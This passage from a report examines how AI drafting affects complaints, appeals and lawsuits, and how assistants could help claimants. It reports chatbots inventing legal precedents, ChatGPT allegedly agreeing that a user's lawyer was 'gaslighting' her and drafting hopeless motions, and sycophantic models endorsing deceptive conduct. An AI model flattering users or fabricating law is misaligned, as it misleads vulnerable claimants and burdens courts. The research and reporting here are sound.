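| US federal lawsuits without a lawyer | A judge | Jurisdiction, a legal theory and specific facts | $405, unless waived | Nearly doubled since ChatGPT's release | Judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints more often; cause unclear | Penalties for false citations |
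| Ombudsmen | An independent investigator | Facts, which staff help to gather | Free | Between −31% and +54% in a year | Unknown | Advice to claimants |
| Councils, schools and employers | The organisation itself | A specific problem that staff can check | Free | Up in many places, flat in some | Unknown | Online forms and proposed word limits |
| Complaints about NHS care | The hospital or practice, then an ombudsman | A plain account of what happened | Free | +6% in 2024–25 | Unknown | Advice and ready-made prompts |
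| US health insurance appeals | The insurer, then an independent reviewer | Proof that the patient meets the insurer's conditions | Usually nothing | No reliable trend | Only the toolmakers' own figures | None known |
| German benefit appeals | A judge, who helps to find the facts | Proof of income, need or illness | Free | Urgent cases +47%, ordinary claims +10% in 2025 | Schmitz and colleagues found no sign of a benefit | Proposed fee for urgent cases |
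| Data protection complaints and information requests | A regulator or the public body | A precise request that the law covers | Free | Complaints up 29% to 60% in 2025 | Unknown | Guidance for staff |

Planning objections are missing because an objector is trying to influence the decision on someone else's application and has no remedy of her own to win.

### When clear wording helps

One explanation that fits the two channels with data is that AI drafting helps when the claimant's difficulty was putting her problem into words and the reader is free to grant a remedy. It should help little when the result depends on evidence she doesn't have, the court's jurisdiction or a procedural step she missed. A bank employee can refund a $35 fee because a letter is clear and reasonable, but a federal judge must dismiss a case that belongs in state court, however clear the letter is.

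Two results are too few to test this properly, and only Shin and colleagues tried to adjust for hidden differences between claimants. A similar adjustment might shrink or even reverse the gap in Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rates.

The finance complaints also fit less well than they first seem to. Most relief in these complaints is a correction to a credit report, which depends on whether the report is factually wrong. The experiments on polished wording covered only monetary relief, which few claimants get.

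Health insurance appeals fit this explanation poorly. The reviewer checks a medical record against a list of requirements and has little room to be generous, so under this explanation AI drafting should help little. But a chatbot can make the same comparison and tell the patient which requirement still lacks proof. If an independent trial confirmed the success rates toolmakers report, the explanation would have to cover help with organising evidence as well as wording.

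Schools and councils fit badly for a different reason. A head teacher has wide discretion and could often put a problem right the same day, so clear wording ought to help. But staff describe letters that accuse colleagues of breaking the law and make everyone defensive. Discretion lets staff respond generously, but it also leaves room for offence to affect their response. A teacher may be reading an accusation against herself, whereas the bank employee has no personal stake in a disputed fee.

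Ombudsmen also have broad discretion, but the explanation predicts only a small benefit in their cases, because an investigator can phone a claimant whose letter is unclear.

The explanation also leaves out harm. In court, a chatbot can weaken a claimant's position by inventing precedents. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford Law School and called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by the AI tools they depend on.

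Researchers could test the explanation better within a single channel. In finance, they could compare complaints that ask for a goodwill refund with disputes about whether a payment took place. In federal court, they could separate dismissals for lack of jurisdiction from dismissals for missing facts. If the explanation is right, AI drafting should raise the success rate of goodwill requests and have no effect on the rate of dismissals for lack of jurisdiction.

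### How Schmitz and colleagues found 84 cases

In August 2026, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan published the widest search for public services under strain from AI use. They covered the same 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. A person checked these first, then models gathered evidence on 2,210 of them and criticised that evidence. A human reviewer then decided which cases to keep, and followed the models' recommendation 98% of the time.

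Each case had to pass three tests. AI had to plausibly make the service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online. There had to be evidence that demand had changed in a way consistent with this. The government body or a reputable outside source had to have attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified for inclusion. Officials named AI as a cause in 58 of them, and in the other 26 only outsiders, such as news outlets, did. Submissions became more complex in 76 cases (90%), more numerous in 50 (60%), and both in 42. The largest group, with 19 cases, was courts and legal services, which included Britain's online service for money claims and South Korea's electronic payment orders.

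The 3.7% figure (84 of 2,288) does not estimate the share of public services under strain from AI, because the model searched for likely candidates instead of sampling at random. The third test also excludes any service where nobody has publicly mentioned AI, however many AI-drafted submissions it receives. Services that use short form fields are especially easy to miss, because an AI-written answer to a field such as "date of incident" looks like anyone else's. The same bias probably inflates the 90% figure, since officials are more likely to suspect AI when they receive a 200-page letter.

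The collection also cannot show that AI caused the changes, because Schmitz and colleagues chose cases in which somebody had already blamed it. People can blame AI on very little evidence. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) describes a report from Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales that notes a rise in the "likely use" of AI in complaints about social services. This is only an impression, though it may be correct. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over several years.

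Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But officials' mistakes could easily coincide, because they read similar news about AI and many of them face rising demand for other reasons. Figures can also become inflated as people repeat them. For example, a 55% rise in urgent applications in one German state became a 55% rise in caseload.

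The cases still help identify which services to worry about. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest pressure where a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of claiming used to keep people away. Federal lawsuits and German benefit appeals fit this pattern. American finance complaints grew fastest but don't fit it, because the form was always free and fairly simple. Credit repair firms and copied letters explain more of that growth than any drop in the complexity of filing.

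Schmitz and colleagues are less alarmed than the Minnesota judge who saw an existential threat to the federal courts. They consider the strain moderate so far and a collapse of services unlikely, and they worry more about what governments will do to protect themselves.

### Who fees and appointments shut out

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, mostly with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance. In England, according to CMS, the charity Parentkind and the Department for Education have advised parents to keep complaints clear and relevant and to use AI "with caution". Such guidance doesn't stop anyone from complaining, but people can ignore it.

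In 14 cases (17%), governments added friction. They can do this quickly, since a fee needs little more than an existing payment system. Friction has reduced demand in earlier surges, but Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether it worked in their own cases. They cite research showing that it most deters poorer people, people with weak digital skills and other vulnerable people.

A fee does not distinguish sound claims from weak ones. The two claims discussed earlier, one for £80 with an even chance of success and one for £4,000 with a one in a hundred chance, are each worth £40 on average. The table shows what is left after a £50 fee, ignoring the claimant's time.

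| Claim | No fee | £50 fee | £50 fee, refunded to winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80, even chance | £40 | −£10 | £15 |
| £4,000, one in a hundred | £40 | −£10 | −£9.50 |

Neither claim is worth bringing at the ordinary fee. A refund makes the sound one worth bringing, because that claimant has an even chance of getting her £50 back, but she still needs to have the money upfront.

In-person appointments exclude people who look after someone, live far away, are too ill to travel or can't take time off work, but they do stop AI agents, which can't turn up at a counter. Most other hurdles are becoming less effective at stopping them. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to tell humans from bots, are no longer reliable. TNO points out that agents could use existing technology to phone a service provider with a synthetic voice.

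In Computer Weekly, Tom Loosemore describes how an AI agent could have written and submitted an appeal against his council tax band with one click, for about 12p. A form with 40 questions might take someone an evening to complete without such an agent, but almost no effort with one. The digital friction that governments introduce in response to AI use will therefore increasingly deter people who do not use AI.

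Length caps are hard on people with several connected problems, who may not know which one matters most legally. A cap does less damage if staff treat the first letter as a summary and ask about the rest.

Some measures create friction for intermediaries rather than for the people they represent. A Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of objection to property tax valuations. Like the British Financial Ombudsman Service's charge for professional representatives, it leaves individuals free to act for themselves. People who need an intermediary may lose out, though a chatbot might now replace some of that help.

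### Why a rate limit does nothing about length

A rate limit caps how many times one person can file, but not the length of each filing. Suppose 1,000 residents each send their council one two-page complaint a year, or 2,000 pages in total. If they start using chatbots and the average complaint grows to 12 pages, the council has 12,000 pages to read. A limit of three complaints per person a year would not reduce that, because each resident files only one.

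In 34 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, submissions became more complex but not more numerous, so a rate limit would not have helped. In the other 50, it would help only if the same people were filing repeatedly, because it wouldn't stop 1,000 new people from each complaining once. A strict limit could even make submissions longer, because someone who is allowed to complain only once a year has good reason to mention everything.

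Rate limits are better suited to a few prolific filers, provided the institution can identify them. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. These systems can also fill in details the government already holds, which would make claiming easier for people who qualify. Anyone without the right documents or a suitable phone would need another way to access the services.

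### Redesign and extra capacity

Governments redesigned part of a service in 13 cases (15%), always on a small scale. South Korea, for example, introduced a service for checking whether a case number is genuine, which reduces the work caused by invented precedents without making it harder to file. TNO describes a Dutch dispute in which a municipality and a court both spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that did not exist. Checking the sources at the start might have saved much of that time.

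Larger changes would do more. TNO suggests paying some benefits automatically to people who qualify, so that nobody has to apply for them, with or without AI. This works only where the government already holds the relevant facts, such as a child's age or a pensioner's income. It would not work for the man with the damaged hip, because no database records how far he can walk. Schmitz and colleagues warn that reforms of this size can take years or decades, so they expect governments to turn to fees and limits when a surge comes.

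An institution can also pay for more staff without charging claimants. England's Housing Ombudsman is free to tenants and funded by landlords. According to Parallel Parliament's *Housing Ombudsman Service*, a minister said that demand would have risen by 500% between 2021 and this year. The ombudsman is raising its fee to £9.64 per home for 2026–27. This keeps the service open to people with no money, but careful landlords help pay for complaints about others.

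The most common of the three responses was for governments to adopt AI tools themselves, which happened in 21 cases (25%). Some use them to sort the views expressed in large numbers of comments on local plans. Nearly all the tools handle one step and leave the decision to a person, partly because many countries restrict automated decisions by law.

Governments are adopting AI for other reasons too. American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half the agency's total, support service delivery and benefits processing. These counts do not show how many agencies adopted AI in response to AI-drafted claims.

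### Letting one person's case help others

Much of the work that chatbots create is repetitive. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* proposes dealing with this by making one person's effort useful to others. mySociety, a British charity, runs WhatDoTheyKnow, which publishes information requests along with the answers. If 40 residents want to know how often bin crews miss their area, the council can answer the first one publicly and the other 39 can read the reply. The charity's site for reporting potholes and broken street lights reduces duplicate reports in a similar way.

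The saving depends on people looking for an existing answer before they write. A chatbot reduces the saving if it immediately offers to draft a request, and would increase it if it searched published answers first. Public bodies also cannot publish answers that contain personal information, which rules out most benefit files and medical complaints.

The result of a refund dispute is harder to share, because publishing it does not refund the next customer. For these disputes, mySociety wants ombudsmen to put more effort into fixing problems for everyone affected. If 500 people complain about the same faulty charge, an ombudsman could investigate it once and press the company to repay them all. AI-drafted complaints might make these shared problems easier to find. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer argue that well-prepared complaints, including AI-drafted ones, can help public bodies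 identify systemic problems.

mySociety wants services that have to ration their attention to choose their criteria openly. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, gives priority to information complaints with a public benefit. The British Academy sets a minimum score for grant applications and then chooses partly at random among those above it, which avoids the work of ranking applications of similar quality. Random choice suits grants better than redress, because an institution owes a remedy to everyone it has wronged.

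mySociety treats planning as a separate problem, because one side's success is the other's failure. If councillors take the number of letters as a sign of strong feeling, both sides have a reason to generate more of them, and neither gains once both do. mySociety would rather have a planning system in which neighbours and developers work out what they can accept, though it does not explain in detail how that would work.

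### When a model decides the complaint

Writing style may matter in new ways once institutions use models to judge complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with real complaints from the American consumer finance database. A language model was told to keep every fact while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. A second model independently produced another 36 versions.

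Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each of which judged the versions it had written. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy and judged both sets. Priest fixed the main predictions in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier work.

On average, style made little difference. The systems slightly favored writing that sounded older, college-educated or better off, but no gap in the share of complaints that won money exceeded half a percentage point. The largest gap came from GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money to roughly 8.8% of the college-style versions and 8.4% of the high-school ones. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from the exploratory stage, the largest gap became 0.84 points, between the high-status and low-status versions.

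Outcomes for individual complaints were less stable. Priest compared pairs of versions of the same complaint and counted how often only one won money.

| System | Pairs with different decisions about money | Complaints where the 36 versions did not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

These figures can exceed the gaps between groups because differences in opposite directions cancel out. If the college version alone wins in three of 100 complaints and the high-school version alone wins in two, the gap between the groups is one percentage point, but in five complaints the wording decided whether the customer got money.

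If GPT-4o-mini had awarded money at random at its usual rate, two versions of a complaint would have received different decisions about 16% of the time. Even so, facts mattered far more than style. Priest also had a model add a documented bank error and a financial loss to some complaints, and rewrite others so that the problem was the customer's own mistake. The gap between these versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest style gap in the same system.

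Some rewrites changed the facts despite the instructions. Two other AI models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of them for a change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. They seldom flagged the same texts, so the true rate is uncertain. But when Priest left out every rewrite that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed 94% as often as before, so altered facts explain little of the instability.

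The study has other limits. The styles are a model's imitations of how groups write, not samples of their writing, and Priest did not test dialects or the English of non-native speakers. Both OpenAI models are well behind current ones. The prompt also included how often companies had granted each remedy. Nobody knows which decisions were correct, so the study can show inconsistency but not error.

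### What this means for people who write without AI

A model had rewritten every version of the complaints Priest tested, so the study did not compare unaided complaints with AI-drafted ones. GPT-4o-mini's preference for educated writing was mainly associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, all of which a chatbot can change in seconds. The results therefore suggest that someone who writes plainly and makes mistakes would lose a little compared with someone who used a chatbot, though probably much less than the 6.9 points that Shin and colleagues estimated when company staff made most of the decisions. The two studies' results are only loosely comparable, because Shin and colleagues counted every kind of relief, while Priest's gaps concern money.

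Repetition could give AI users a larger advantage. For 14.6% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini awarded money to some versions and refused it to others. A customer with a chatbot can produce ten versions in a few minutes and, if the company accepts repeat complaints, submit them until one succeeds. Someone writing without a chatbot will probably stop after one or two. A limit on repeat complaints about the same facts would make the process fairer, as long as people could complain again if they had new evidence.

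The choice of chatbot may also matter. Jev's estimate of the chance that a complaint deserved money varied between versions of the complaint. About 47% of that variation came from which model had done the rewriting, and under 2% came from consistent effects of the writer's apparent background. Most of these shifts were too small to change the decision.

A company could try to remove the effect of style by having a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain prose before another model judges it. On 500 complaints, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, and the system stayed as sensitive to the facts as before. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, so younger and less educated styles did slightly better. It also did not make individual decisions noticeably more consistent. A majority vote over three rewritten styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate only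 from 4.1% to 3.6%.

Rewording reveals unstable decisions better than it fixes them, so a company could judge two versions of each complaint and send it to a member of staff when the results differ. With GPT-4o-mini, about 4 in every 100 complaints would go to staff, though comparing two versions would miss many of the unstable ones. The employee should read what the customer wrote rather than the plain version, because Priest found that standardised complaints sounded less emotional, and distress can be the first sign that a customer is vulnerable.

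## What an assistant should do for someone seeking redress

Facts matter more than polish in most of the channels described so far. An AI assistant can therefore help most before it drafts anything, by finding out what happened, what the person wants and what she can prove.

Suppose a woman in England rents a flat from a housing association. Damp is spreading across her son's bedroom wall, and nobody has come to look at it. She tells a chatbot that her landlord is ignoring her and asks for a legal letter that will frighten them.

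### Questions before drafting

The assistant should first ask the person what happened, when, and what they want done about it, because people without legal training often don't know which details matter. In an experiment described in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay people were worse at reporting the relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay people's claims lower overall.

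The tenant says she noticed the damp in September. She phoned the landlord on 28 September, filled in its repairs form on 12 October and emailed on 2 November. The wall gets wet when it rains. Her four-year-old son now sleeps in her room, and she has spent £140 on a dehumidifier. She wants the wall repaired and her money back, and she does not want to go to court.

The assistant then needs to find the right body and the deadline, which depend on who the landlord is. A housing association tenant complains to the landlord first and can later go to the Housing Ombudsman, normally within a year of the landlord's final answer. Most private tenants can't use that ombudsman and would ask the council to inspect instead. The tenant has reported repairs three times but has not made a complaint. Once she does, the landlord should acknowledge the complaint within five working days and normally answer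 within another ten.

Next comes a list of the evidence and its gaps.

| What she needs to show | What she has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| She reported the damp | The form's reference number and her email | A record of the phone call, which may be in her call log |
| The damp is serious | Six dated photographs | A photograph taken just after rain |
| It has harmed her family | The lost bedroom and a £140 receipt | Any medical opinion linking her son's cough to the mould |
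| The building is at fault | The wall gets wet when it rains | An inspection to find the cause |

The assistant can use this list to say how strong each part of the claim is. Her complaint about the delay is strong because the landlord's own records should confirm two of the reports. She has a reasonable case for the £140, but a claim that the mould made her son ill would currently fail for lack of evidence. The assistant shouldn't put a percentage on any part of the claim, because the Housing Ombudsman's overall upheld rate covers many kinds of dispute and doesn't measure her chance of winning.

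*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) suggests that tools for the public should state what is known, what is assumed and what the user must confirm locally. In this case, the dates are known, it is an assumption that rain is getting through the wall, and the assistant should ask the tenant to confirm the landlord's complaints procedure.

### Two letters about the same damp

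A chatbot that skipped these questions might produce four pages that begin like this:

> I write to place you on formal notice of your egregious and continuing breaches of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010. For over six months, toxic black mould has rendered the property uninhabitable. As a direct result of your negligence, my son has developed asthma. Unless you pay £10,000 within seven days, I shall commence legal proceedings without further notice.

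A better letter fits on one page:

> 23 November 2026
>
> **Formal complaint: damp at 14 Mill Court**
>
> This is a formal complaint about damp in my son's bedroom, which nobody has inspected.
>
> I reported it by phone on 28 September, on your repairs form on 12 October (reference R20417) and by email on 2 November.
>
> The outside wall gets wet when it rains. Black mould now covers about a metre of the wall under the window. My son is four and has slept in my room since 15 October. I bought a dehumidifier for £140 on 17 October, but the mould is still spreading.
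>
> I would like you to:
>
> 1. inspect the wall and tell me in writing what is causing the damp
> 2. repair it and remove the mould
> 3. refund the £140
> 4. compensate us for the time we have been unable to use the bedroom.
>
> Under Awaab's Law, you should have investigated within 10 working days of my report. Please give me a date for the inspection by 30 November. You can phone me after 3 pm.
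>
> I attach six dated photographs, my email and the receipt.

Each change makes the letter easier to act on or harder to dispute.

| Long draft | One-page letter | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Three Acts of Parliament | One rule with a time limit | She has described nothing that supports a discrimination claim, and staff would have to check each Act |
| "Over six months" | Three dates | She noticed the damp in September, so the landlord could show that six months is wrong |
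| "Developed asthma" | Her son has moved out of his room | No doctor has diagnosed asthma |
| £10,000 in seven days | Repairs, £140 and compensation for the room | She wants the repairs most, and nothing supports £10,000 |
| A threat to sue | A request for an inspection date | She doesn't plan to sue, and a threat may send the letter to a lawyer instead of a surveyor |

The letter also keeps her plain way of talking, so she can answer questions about it. The compensation request came from the assistant asking whether she wanted anything for the lost bedroom. An assistant can suggest a remedy, but it must not invent an illness, a measurement, a witness or a conversation. If she couldn't remember when she phoned, the assistant should write "late September" rather than guess a date.

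Awaab's Law, named after the boy whose death from mould exposure led to it, has applied to social landlords in England since October 2025. The assistant should read the official guidance to confirm that the time limit covers her case, then give her the link. If it can't check the rule, it should leave the rule out, since the complaint would work without it.

For some answers, the assistant should stop drafting and refer her to a person. If water is near an electrical socket, she needs to phone the landlord's emergency line, and if her son is struggling to breathe, he needs a doctor. If she has received an eviction notice or court papers, she should speak to a housing adviser before replying. The assistant should also warn her that withholding rent could put her home at risk. Once she has sent the letter, the assistant should tell her when to expect a reply and not offer to draft another letter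 before then. If the landlord then repairs the wall and makes a fair offer, the assistant should tell her the offer is fair, even if she is still angry.

### How well models interview and advise

Tests suggest that models are better at collecting facts than at working out which ones matter. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. Each client told one side's version of the dispute, and the model had up to ten turns with the client before writing a legal memo. A panel of other models then compared the memo with the court's findings.

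The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the questions that legal experts thought necessary. It scored 0.56 out of 1 for legal reasoning, a measure that combines how well it interpreted the facts and how many legal issues it resolved. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best assistants can do now.

Collecting facts is not enough. When a simulated client claimed an unpaid performance bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it accepted the client's view that this was a case of underpaid wages. It did not first establish whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to a bonus, and its memo resolved none of the issues the experts had listed.

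The models did worst with clients who deferred to them or said little, and had fewer problems with clients who argued. This is worrying because someone who is ashamed of a debt or afraid of her employer may give short answers and accept whatever the chatbot suggests. A good assistant would ask again in simpler terms and leave unknown facts blank. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) raises a related problem in questions about legal rights and eligibility for 50 American government benefits, where the answer should depend on the law and not on how the user writes.

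Most legal tests miss these problems because lawyers have already sorted the facts in the questions. Lou and Shin added typing errors and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 law exam questions, and the accuracy of three OpenAI models generally fell. The models were small and already old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones, but real claimants do write messy accounts.

Models also make mistakes on rules with several layers of exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested them on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong, each time rejecting someone who qualified. By April, its error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake sell a rival system for deciding eligibility, but their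 own results show that a published error rate can quickly go out of date.

Specialist software makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal research tools on American unemployment benefit law. Asked which states help unemployed people start businesses, Lexis+ AI found only six of the ten states on the original official list. Other errors came from misreading laws on child support deductions as permission to recover food assistance debts. A claimant who followed the link in such an answer would find a real law and might not notice that it was about child support.

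### When the assistant agrees too easily

A person with a grievance usually gives only her own side, and a model that has no other account will tend to build on it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People also trusted the sycophantic models more.

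Flattery does not always worsen decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average, on tasks that had a correct answer. The study does not rule out harm in more personal matters, such as a dispute with an employer or a school. Zhang and colleagues' bonus case is closer to what claimants do, and in that case the model used its legal knowledge to support a theory it had not tested.

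An assistant can help by asking what the other side would say. If a tenant complains about mould, the housing association might reply that she never opens the windows and that condensation caused it. Knowing this, she can photograph the wall after rain to see whether water is getting in. Asking the question helps her strengthen her case and see how it might fail.

Almost nobody has tested whether such help changes results for claimants. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate, but caseworkers are trained staff. The evidence on claimants is mostly anecdotal. Soliman describes a man at a San Francisco legal clinic who used AI to summarise hundreds of pages of documents. A lawyer could then tell him what to do next, and the whole process took under half an hour. Soliman's survey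 of self-represented ChatGPT users had seven participants.

### A chatbot built for Indian consumers

*Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of the same name, meaning "justice to consumers", designed specifically for consumer disputes in India. People there first complain to the company and can then turn to a national helpline or a consumer court. They don't need a lawyer, but authorities often reject complaints that go to the wrong place or don't meet the legal requirements.

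The chatbot runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The chatbot first rewrites the user's message as a question that makes sense on its own. It then searches a collection of 942 questions and answers about consumer law, covering 23 sectors, and passes the four closest matches to the model along with the conversation so far. It can also draw on 570 court judgments that legal experts summarised. If the collection does not cover a question, the chatbot should say that it doesn't know.

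The chatbot's instructions require it to ask one question at a time, use only facts from the user or the collection, and guide people through the available remedies before helping them draft a complaint. These rules address several of the failures seen elsewhere, including invented details and letters to the wrong body. But the instruction not to reveal that it used the supplied material is a mistake, because claimants need to know where a legal rule came from so they can check it.

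GPT-4o-mini rated 65 conversations with the chatbot Grahak-Nyay on a five-point scale. The average scores were 4.65 for helpfulness, 3.61 for accuracy and 3.12 for brevity. The gap between the first two suggests that advice can seem helpful and still be wrong. In a separate comparison, legal experts rated Grahak-Nyay above ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 and two Llama models for helpfulness and brevity, and about level with the larger models for accuracy.

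A small model could compete with much larger ones, which suggests that a narrow, well-organised source of law helps a lot. But current chatbots are far better than those in the comparison, and many can search official websites. The researchers also did not test whether people who used Grahak-Nyay got their money back.

### Legal advice and the companies' terms

Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. People may represent themselves, and a friend without a licence may give them general legal information, but generally may not advise them on their case or draft their court papers. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot is giving information or practising law, since it can explain a rule to anyone and then apply it to one person's documents. England is more permissive. Anyone may give legal advice there, but only authorised people may conduct someone else's court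 case.

Some courts offer tools that provide legal information rather than advice. The federal court in the Northern District of New York has a chatbot called Pro Se Pal, which Soliman says can help a defendant prepare papers but cannot give legal advice. Pierga (2026) writes in *GPT, Esquire* that Alaska's courts also have a chatbot and train clerks and librarians to help people who arrive with AI-drafted documents.

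AI companies' terms restrict legal advice more than their products do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and its terms say users should not treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, businesses that use Claude to give consumers legal guidance must have a qualified professional review it. Yet both companies' chatbots readily discuss individual disputes. A disclaimer at the end of a confident answer gives little protection to someone who can't afford a lawyer, so the assistant should also tell them which part of the answer is uncertain.

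### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in Chicago may help determine who is responsible when a chatbot encourages a hopeless case. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024, and the court dismissed her case permanently. When she later asked her lawyer about reopening it, he explained that she had signed away that right.

Nippon alleges that Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the complaint as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to bring another lawsuit.

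Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse the chatbot (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026).

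*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a tension in OpenAI's defence. The company calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but also says ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to assist an abuse of the courts. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. Kalish also points out that Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, not the 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit better. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

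Eran Kahana, a lawyer writing in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, argues that the failure came from ChatGPT's design, not from a hallucination. Kahana wants the system to refuse when a question crosses from legal information into legal practice. That would have prevented these filings, but it would also deny help to a tenant who needs to know whether a repair deadline applies to her.

If Nippon's account is right, the chatbot already had the decisive fact, because the lawyer's letters explained the settlement. A candid assistant could have told Dela Torre that courts reopen settled cases only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud, and asked whether she had evidence that any applied. It could then have suggested a second opinion from another lawyer, but it had no basis for judging her lawyer's motives.

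### Who else can read the chat

Conversations with a chatbot can be used as evidence, and American courts have started to decide when. The disputes mostly concern work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot demand. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) compares four rulings from 2026.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
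| *United States v. Heppner* | A criminal defendant with a lawyer, acting without the lawyer's direction | Not protected |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | A self-represented plaintiff | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | A self-represented litigant | Protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | A self-represented defendant | Protected; the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |

In *Morgan*, the judge reasoned that someone without a lawyer is "simultaneously the party and the advocate". The judge in *Warner* treated the plaintiff's AI chats as her own thought process, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the *Warner* court also described AI programs as "tools, not persons", so it did not equate using one with showing the material to an opponent.

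These rulings do not bind most other courts, and they protect only material that someone prepares with a lawsuit in mind. A chat about a bank complaint might not qualify if the customer was not thinking of suing. According to *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point for AI* (Smith, 2026), the *Morgan* ruling also bars litigants in that case from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless its provider has agreed by contract not to train on them.

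Before an assistant asks for documents, it should tell the user that the conversation creates a record she may later have to explain, including any request to "make it sound worse than it was". It should be particularly careful with letters from her own lawyer, because sharing them could weaken the letters' legal protection.

### Whose time the assistant should protect

An assistant should tell a claimant if she will probably lose, then help her make the claim honestly if she still wants to, even though answering it makes work for someone else. Suppose her claim against a council has a one in ten chance of winning £3,000, so it is worth £300 to her on average, and answering it costs the council £600 in staff time. An assistant that weighed both sides equally would tell her not to send it. She should still get help because the council owes her an answer, and if it made a mistake, she should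 not have to bear the loss to save it money. She would also have good reason to distrust an assistant that put the council's convenience ahead of her claim.

An assistant should not help a user win by wearing the other side down. An employer might pay £1,000 to end a baseless claim that would cost £5,000 to fight, and chatbots make such claims easy to produce. The assistant should refuse to write allegations the user knows are false, or dozens of near-identical filings meant to exhaust the people who must answer them, because these are dishonest or abusive. A low chance of success alone is not a reason to refuse.

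Padding is an easier case because it wastes the reader's time and gains the claimant nothing. If a chatbot adds five irrelevant laws to each of 100,000 letters, and staff spend ten minutes checking each law, the checking takes about 83,000 hours. No single user would notice the problem, so developers need to make short letters the default.

### Telling someone that her claim is weak

An assistant can mislead a claimant by encouraging a bad claim or discouraging a good one. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, 300 of them have valid claims, and the assistant misjudges one in ten of each kind. It encourages 70 people with bad claims and turns away 30 with good ones. An ombudsman or judge can reject the 70 bad claims, though this takes time and disappoints the claimants. Probably nobody will ever find the 30 people with good claims, because they never complain. The errors Simpson and colleagues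 saw in March were of this harder-to-find kind, with the model rejecting people who qualified.

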